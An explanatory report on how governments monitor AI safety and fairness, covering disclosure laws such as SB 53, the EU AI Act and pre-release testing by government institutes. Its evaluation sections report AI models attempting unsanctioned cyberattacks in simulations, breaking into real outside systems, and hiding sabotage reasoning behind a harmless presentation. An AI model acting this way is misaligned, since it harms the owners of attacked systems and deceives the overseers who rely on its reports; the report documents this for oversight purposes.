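# How governments monitor the safety and fairness of AI systems

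## What it means for a government to monitor AI

Government monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) is the repeated collection of information about AI systems and their effects, so that officials can notice changes and act on them. Governments already do something similar for prices, road traffic and infectious disease. AI is harder to monitor, mainly because private companies hold most of the evidence. The company that builds an AI model knows what data it used, what problems its own tests found and much about how customers use the product. Officials learn these things only if the company publishes them, if a law requires the company to disclose them, or if they run their own tests. Quite possibly nobody has kept a record of who gets hurt.

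*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers out of 100 on how much they publish. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. The drop from 58 probably overstates the change, since the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, most of the companies they had scored before lost points, including Amazon (2), OpenAI (14) and Meta (29). The index covers only public information, so a government with a confidential channel to a company may know more than the score suggests.

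Models that a company keeps for its own use are even harder for governments to observe. Developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own AI research, and according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), the lack of information about these models keeps policymakers from assessing the risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators. Whether a law covers a company can depend on how much computing power the company used to train a model, what the model can do and how the company is using it. But the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown the law applies. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

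### Basic terms

A *model* is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* is a model together with its instructions, tools, data sources and interface. The *developer* is the organisation that builds a model or system (called the "provider" in EU law). The *deployer* is the organisation that uses a system in its own work.

When an employer buys software to rank job applications, the employer is the deployer. One company may have trained the underlying language model, and another may have built the ranking software around it. The evidence is split among all three. The model company has its test results, the software company knows what instructions it gave the model, and only the employer knows who got an interview.

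A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now.

*Safety* here means avoiding injury, misuse and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. *Fairness* means not treating some groups of people worse than others without good reason. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. Software that ranks job applicants may mark down older people for no good reason but have no dangerous knowledge, while a chatbot may treat everyone equally but explain how to make a poison. A single conversation can show that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, but detecting unfair treatment often requires comparing many decisions by group.

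*Measurement* means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about an AI system or its effects. *Monitoring* means repeating measurements over time, so that people notice changes and can act on them. Both definitions follow *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), which stresses repetition because developers keep updating their products with new data. After such updates, a system that met a fairness requirement in January may not meet it in June.

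Companies also use the word "monitoring". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "continuous monitoring" as the ongoing, automated observation and control of AI systems in use. A developer or deployer can do this for its own product. A government may well want the results, but the company has decided what to look for.

### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in August 2021 that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI. They argued that face recognition, deepfakes and biased software had caught governments off guard, although the underlying techniques had been in development for well over a decade. Officials mostly learned about AI by calling experts together, which was slow and haphazard. The field was publishing many papers and test scores, but governments were making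 no systematic use of them.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor two broad things. One was systems already in use: whether they show harmful biases, whether they still work in unfamiliar surroundings (researchers call this robustness), and whether people could use them to cause harm. Where no good test existed, the government would pay for one. For example, a set of recordings in different regional accents would show which ones speech recognition handles badly.

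The other was progress in research, which governments would follow through publications and scores on benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed set of tasks). They would also track the computing power, data and money going into each field, which can give earlier warning than the scores do. Comparing scores between benchmarks can also be informative. For example, researchers have made harder versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing image recognition, out of unusual photographs, cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise on the original and lag on the harder versions, the technology's capability is improving faster than its reliability.

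Governments could use monitoring to check whether AI systems on the market comply with the law, set common methods for impact assessments, direct research funding, compare their country with others, and get early warning of risks and opportunities. They could also publish rankings, which would give companies a reason to compete on fairness, much as the Energy Star label does for the efficiency of appliances.

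The proposal was fairly cautious about organisation. It recommended that governments set the objectives and keep the core data, contract out some of the technical work, and begin with small pilot projects. The failure Whittlestone and Clark expected was a measurement office with no real connection to policymakers.

They were also cautious about access. In a footnote they asked for no more than an ordinary customer could get, and ruled out privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. That is enough to test a product on sale, but not to examine training data, internal test results or an unreleased model. Later proposals went further. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) applied the same idea to the United Kingdom, and recommended that companies disclose information such as their use of computing power and that the government ask to be told when leading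 laboratories begin large training runs. The institute, a British research body, worried that a government dependent on what companies chose to share would get a skewed picture. Its example was OpenAI, which had withheld the size, hardware, training data and training method of GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the resulting law is the most extensive in any of the places covered here. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It bans some practices outright. Its most detailed duties for systems apply to *high-risk systems*, which are those with a listed use, such as hiring, education or law enforcement, and those that are regulated products, such as medical devices,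 or safety parts of them. Separate rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content and the developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, the first bans applied from 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Enforcement of the bans and these duties began on 2 August 2026, when most of the labelling and other transparency rules also took effect. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

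The delay has a lot to do with measurement. The European Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the law's general requirements into technical standards, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. Such standards are voluntary, but according to the Commission, companies use them to learn what they must do, and authorities use them to learn what they must check. National governments were also late. Each had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis from the summer of 2026, found that only a limited number, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of a contact point. The European Union therefore had a law on high-risk AI before it had the standards for checking compliance or, in many countries, the authorities to do the checking. Whittlestone and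 Clark had warned in 2021 that without active government involvement in the standards, industry might end up assessing its own work.

### How the predictions have fared

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Nobody can clearly judge whether the predictions were right, because governments adopted part of the proposal. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all now have public bodies that test or supervise advanced models.

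Whittlestone and Clark expected companies to take advantage of the lack of measurement and release harmful technology that governments had no tools to deal with. "Nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people without their consent, fit that prediction. The AI Act's original list of bans did not mention them. A Commission review in May 2026 identified a possible gap, the amending regulation in July referred to an "urgent need" for a prohibition, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It is less clear that measurement would have helped. Whittlestone and Clark listed deepfakes among governments' problems in 2021, so officials had some notice of the technology but lacked a rule against these apps.

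They also expected the information gap to widen, so that new products would surprise policymakers into passing hurried and imprecise laws. New products did surprise policymakers. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the Parliament and the member states had to add one. It is harder to show that the gap widened. The average transparency score went from 37 in 2023 to 58 and back to 40, which looks more like a persistent gap than a growing one. "Hurried and imprecise" doesn't fit very well either. The 2026 amendments passed in about nine months, but their main effect was to slow the law down, and the European Union spelled out the nudification ban in great detail, including exceptions for medical images.

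Their remaining prediction was that others would fill the gap, most likely privately funded bodies with narrow commercial aims. Much of the published testing of AI models does come from the companies that developed them. Wan and colleagues found that developers often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and that none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only some gave outside evaluators access before release. But university researchers produced the index that reported these findings, so not all of the monitoring is done by commercial bodies.

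### What governments do

"Monitoring" covers several jobs, and a government can do some of them without the others.

- It can measure. The European Commission's research service has followed AI development through its AI Watch project, which concluded, as the Ada Lovelace Institute reports, that performance benchmarks alone do not tell policymakers what AI systems can do.
- It can set standards, or ask others to write them, as the Commission did with CEN and CENELEC.
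- It can test products itself, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did with more than a hundred face recognition systems.
- It can collect reports. In November 2025 the Commission published a form on which developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents.
- It can investigate. On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
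- It can enforce. The AI Office can fine a company that breaks the rules, and can charge a company that refuses an inspection for each day of the refusal.
- It can use AI in its own work, for instance to score applications for permits and licences.

Different kinds of monitoring require very different powers. Anyone with a customer account can do some of the measuring and testing, which is why the 2021 proposal required so few powers. But a government needs a statute to compel a company to answer questions.

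### Governments as users and promoters of AI

Using AI conflicts with a government's other jobs, because finding a fault in its own system is embarrassing. Promoting AI creates a similar conflict. Under the 2021 proposal, governments would have used the same infrastructure to look for harm and to support their national AI industries. One of its examples was Britain's National Health Service, which might release patient data and hold competitions to stimulate commercial work on medical diagnosis. A health service in that position supplies the data, buys the product and is supposed to protect patients, and bad test results would be unwelcome to it in at least one of those roles.

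Secrecy makes the problem worse in diplomacy and defence. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), governments have limited ability to scrutinise the AI systems they use in foreign policy. Much of that use is classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell even whether many states depend on the same few models.

European law deals with the conflict only in part. In the 2026 regulation, the European Union acknowledged that biased scoring tools for permits and licences can shut some groups out of public services. It therefore allowed organisations that use such tools to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, where they need it to find and correct bias. But as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the new provision does not require anyone to check for bias. An authority whose tool falls outside the high-risk list can choose whether to check it under this provision.

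The law on high-risk systems is in one respect stricter for the public sector. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, however, its developers and the authorities that use it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

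## Collecting information from companies and users

To learn how people use AI and with what results, a government has to gather information from many organisations. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this information into three kinds. *Integration information* covers which models companies build into which products, and which industries buy those products. *Usage information* covers what people do with the products. *Impact and incident information* covers effects, such as accidents, near misses and changes in employment.

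Different organisations hold each kind of information. The *host*, the company that runs the model on its servers, usually has the integration information, because it knows who its customers are and how much they use the model. The company that builds an application on the model usually has the usage information. The host processes the same conversations, but its customers often expect it not to look at them. Companies may not see the effects, and a job applicant whom a program ranked last may never learn that a program was involved. Stein and colleagues therefore expect information about effects to come mostly from outside observation, such as surveys of affected people.

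One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the application, so it has both integration and usage information. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it on its cloud and other companies build applications with it. A government that questioned only Mistral would probably learn little about how people use the model.

The paper mainly argues that governments should link the three kinds of information. Suppose that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems. Integration information would show this shared reliance, usage information would show how many applicants the systems rank, and hiring outcomes would show whether some groups are at a disadvantage. Complaints alone are hard to interpret. A hundred complaints about a tool would be alarming if it had ranked a thousand people, but much less so if it had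 ranked ten million.

Stein and colleagues list specific data points that governments could start requesting, including these five:

| Data point | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use by industry | Finds critical industries that rely too heavily on a few models | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Helps regulators decide what to look at first | May also reveal gaps in the market |
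| How far an application uses tools, such as a web browser | Indicates how independently it could act | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Lets researchers study over-reliance, flattery and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who know they are sharing are not a typical sample |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measures misuse and how well safeguards work | Gives companies a reason to detect less misuse; may help attackers |

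The figures on refused requests would be especially hard to interpret, because a company that reports very few may have users who rarely attempt misuse, or it may not be checking for misuse.

### Methods of collection

The simplest way for governments to get information from AI companies is to ask for it. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggested that leading laboratories voluntarily send the British government reports on their largest training runs, if possible at least a month before training and a month before release. The reports would give the computing power used and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a team of about three people would analyse them. This would warn officials earlier than testing a finished product could. But companies decide whether to take part and what to leave out, so the government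 will hear most from those that are already cooperative.

A legal duty to provide information also reaches companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets Britain's Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys, and Stein and colleagues see this as a useful model for AI. Officials still get answers only to the questions they ask, and they need to know the industry fairly well to ask good ones. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that compulsory or duplicate requests might lower the quality of the information companies send.

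A *register* is a list to which companies or public bodies must add their systems. China's internet regulator has run one since 2022 for recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Companies file a description and a security assessment of their own algorithm, and the public sees a short summary. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, though it will probably hold little before the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments publish what each of their tools does, why they use it and who is responsible for it. Registers help people find out which systems exist, but they contain little about how well a system works or how it treats different groups, and nothing about systems that their owners failed to declare.

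Governments can survey businesses about their AI use without relying on AI companies for data. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the answers show how adoption varies by industry. Surveys can also cover models that a business runs on its own computers. However, the person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues do with their private accounts, and questions about adoption don't measure harm.

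Some developers publish statistics about their own users. Anthropic, for example, has released breakdowns of the kinds of work people use its Claude models for. Such figures can draw on millions of real conversations, far more than any survey could collect. But the company chooses the categories and the time period, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the logs.

Researchers with access to the logs could study questions that the company has no interest in asking. Without that access, they have collected conversations from users instead. WildChat is a dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them. It shows what individual exchanges look like, but people who know that researchers will read their chats probably leave out what safety officials would most like to see. Stein and colleagues want governments to also support access to companies' non-public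 data, as the European Union has begun to do for large online platforms.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US state law to require safety disclosures from frontier developers. The law's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the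 model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* and follow it. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

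Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law lets companies put this information in a *system card*, the safety document that most of them already published with new models.

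California law does not require a transparency report for a model used only inside the company. However, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not specify what these summaries should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests including details such as how long the models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

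Large developers that break these rules, fail to report a critical safety incident or don't follow their own framework face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 does not cover fairness. If a model rated older job applicants lower across California, the harm would fall far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the developer would not have to disclose it.

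### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to address this dilemma by producing the evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

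So far the law does more to build trust than to verify what companies report. It gives officials documents to read but no power to inspect a company or test a model, and it sets no standard for the documents. A California Assembly analysis of the bill noted that it "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues themselves regard the law as a first step and conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of the report's writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the outcome.

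### Whistleblowers

If a company leaves something out of its documents, its staff may be the only people who know. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a *covered employee* who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

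The definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who noticed a problem would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The new protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator. Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only anonymised totals, which the Attorney General must publish every year from 2027.

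### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither is in force yet. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, frontier developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on large developers. Many of the definitions now match California's. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes one important difference, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office could perhaps specify what a good disclosure contains without waiting for the legislature.

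Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law adds a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier version of New York's law required audits, but the state dropped the requirement after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois rules on state disclosures and whistleblowers take effect on 1 January 2027, and those on frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

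*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the stricter proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute thinks such modest laws are the right place to start. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

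### What companies have published so far

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three tiers for each kind of risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of the tiers. The models' system cards used an older internal scheme, the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, the older scheme does not assess loss of control.

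The Midas Project alleges that these omissions broke the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements. Only a court can settle the legal question, but anyone can compare the framework with the system cards and see that the tiers are missing. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers without publishing them or never assigned them.

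An earlier dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 whose cyber capability OpenAI rated as high. The watchdog The Midas Project argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". Such ambiguity is a predictable problem with a law that fines companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves, because vague promises are harder to break.

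Companies also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision would tell a reader what had changed. Across the eight revisions Zhu traced that came with a written account, the accounts did not clearly identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. The figure falls to 30% if changes count as disclosed when the company named the general subject without giving the substance or direction. Google DeepMind, for instance, once set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A later version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

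Across all the revisions Zhu traced, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

These numbers are somewhat uncertain. Language models did much of the classification, and no one other than Zhu checked it independently. Many of the documents are general safety frameworks rather than the ones SB 53 requires. The rate of unclear changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, but this is too few revisions to judge the law's effect. Still, SB 53 requires companies to justify a change but not to list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring the list, which would burden companies very little.

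### Objections and replies

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and would object if officials read the conversations. Most of the data points that Stein and colleagues propose are totals that contain no personal information, so the privacy objection applies mainly to chat logs. Developers already scan these logs for misuse, mostly with automated tools. They can also extract statistics from them without handing over the conversations. Anthropic described one tool for this, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries together, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. A government could receive the descriptions and counts without the logs, but rare uses, such as a handful of people seeking help with a weapon, may fall below the minimum size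 and not be reported.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. A competitor could learn of a new model from a figure for computing power, or learn how a company does its research from a detailed account of internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, with publication after a short delay where possible. SB 53 takes a similar approach. Companies may black out trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't expressly let the Office of Emergency Services demand that text, so an official who doubts the justification may have trouble checking it. Complete confidentiality also has risks. Stein and colleagues point to other industries in which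 governments offered it and commercial interests conflicted with public safety.

The cost of providing information depends on what the government requests. Large developers already count their users and run standard tests on new models, so reporting the results adds little cost. Running difficult tests on every internal version would be expensive, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests running them after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Smaller companies are exempt from most of the work under SB 53. The government also has to pay people to read the reports. Stein and colleagues warn that the quality of monitoring can be poor if companies pay for it instead.

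The data could also be *misused*. A list of ways people have got around a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Mulani and Whittlestone think that a small government unit with strict security would be unlikely to leak, and SB 53 limits access to the internal-use reports to staff who need to know. Mulani and Whittlestone were also concerned that companies might stop running tests that could produce bad news. They suggested promising companies limits on how the government would use the results, perhaps including protection from liability. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it does not fine a company for a bad test result as such. But a bad result can trigger expensive commitments under the company's own framework, so companies still have some incentive not to run the tests.

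Governments have more difficulty collecting information about AI models that run on private hardware. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, which lets anyone with suitable computers run it. If a business rents those computers from a large cloud company, a government can still ask the cloud company for information. If people run the model on their own machines, the usage information is spread among thousands of small holders, and there is no practical way to collect it all. Stein and colleagues favour watermarks and other marks of origin in AI-generated content, which would make some of this use visible from outside. However, people who run their own copy can probably remove many of these marks, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. For such models, a government has to rely mainly on surveys and reports of harm.

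## Testing models before release

Company disclosures are mostly the company's own account of a model. Officials who test the model themselves get evidence that does not depend on what the company chose to look for. These tests, called *evaluations*, are structured checks of what a model can do or how it behaves. Governments have mostly evaluated frontier models, and they prefer to do so before release, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch.

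Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, has tested AI models before release since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major US frontier developer was taking part voluntarily, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

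### The steps of an evaluation

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes the process in detail. The developer and the testers first agree on which version of the model the testers will get, which safeguards the developer will switch off and how long the testers will have. AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, because the questions would lose their value if developers trained later models on them. To protect information about unreleased models, AISI also gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the details.

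Next, the testers choose which capabilities to test. AISI has concentrated on help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, manipulation of people's beliefs, models that act without human oversight, and the strength of safeguards, but not on unfair treatment. For each danger, the testers write a *risk model*, an account of how the capability could cause real-world harm, and design the test to fit it. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for example, the questions should sound like a beginner's. Nobody can safely check whether an AI model would help someone carry out a large-scale attack, so testers use safer tasks that need similar skills. They then have to show, with experts' help, that these tasks are a good substitute.

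AISI uses four main methods:

- Automated question sets cover many subjects quickly. A language model grades the answers with a marking guide that experts wrote, and AISI checks its grades against theirs.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system.
- In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model or to defeat its safeguards.
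- Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring what officials want to know, which is whether a model makes an attacker more capable than a search engine would. But they are slow and difficult to design, so testers cannot run one for every danger. AISI uses scores from automated tests mainly to decide what to investigate further, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

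To save time, AISI designs its tests, reviews them and drafts the report before it receives the model. This also makes it harder for the testers to change the method after seeing the results. After testing, AISI reports to the developer, which can fix weak safeguards before launch. AISI thinks the science is too immature to certify a model as safe based on these tests.

In Britain, the developer decides whether to release a model, and AISI has no power to make it wait. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions in simulated cyber evaluations. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released it anyway. This was not necessarily reckless, because AISI had tested the model without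 the cyber filters that exist to block such attacks.

### How access changes the results

Testers with an ordinary customer account can examine the product that the public will use. But if it refuses to explain how to make a poison, they cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or a safeguard blocked the answer. This matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguard.

AISI therefore asks for more access than a customer gets. It wants a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing, and the ability to switch filters on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 5% of dangerous questions with its safeguards on and 80% with them off. Its safety then depends almost entirely on the safeguards, so the testers should spend their time attacking them. If the figure is 5% both times,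 the model probably lacks the knowledge. A tester with a customer account couldn't tell these two cases apart, because with the safeguards on the figure is 5% in both.

Even with the safeguards off, testers may underestimate a model. Better prompts, software tools or extra training can bring out abilities that a simple test misses. AISI tries all three, but says it is far from showing that its results are close to what a determined attacker could achieve. When a government reports that a model "could not" do something, it often means that the testers could not get the model to do it in the time they had.

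Testers can learn things from internal records that neither kind of test reveals. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and AISI has compared this reasoning with what models tell users. In cases where a model was continuing sabotage it had already reasoned about, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

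Records of past tests are useful too. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

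### How much time testers need

AISI has described three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results suggest a dangerous increase in capability, testers move to the second tier and spend another one to two weeks on methods designed for that model, including some expert red teaming. The most thorough tier adds full red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, and can take several weeks. A month of access is enough for the first two tiers, but testers might not finish the third in that time.

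The model may also still be changing during this period. Testers who get an early version have more time, but their results may not apply to the final product. Waiting for the final version avoids this problem but leaves the developer less time to fix anything. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but said that how similar the two must be is an open question.

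### Arrangements in four places

| Place | Who tests | Does release need approval? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI and security agencies, if the developer agrees | Not formally | Little, since the benchmarks are classified and the framework is unpublished |
| United Kingdom | AISI, if the developer agrees | No | Some test reports |
| European Union | The developer, though the AI Office can also test | Not for general-purpose models | Mostly what the developer publishes |
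| China | The developer or a contractor, then officials | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | Which services have completed the process |

### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The early release is meant to let these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, repair their systems before attackers get the model. The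 order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Keeping the benchmarks secret stops developers from training their models to pass them. But it also means that outside researchers cannot check whether the tests measure the right things, and a developer may have to ask the government whether its own model is covered. The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so under the order's wording, a model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered even if it was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons.

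The Congressional Research Service (CRS) briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets. CRS also points out that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target.

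The administration finished the framework for these reviews at the start of August and decided not to publish it. A White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from leaked details that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the results should apply to the finished product, but a serious problem would probably delay the release.

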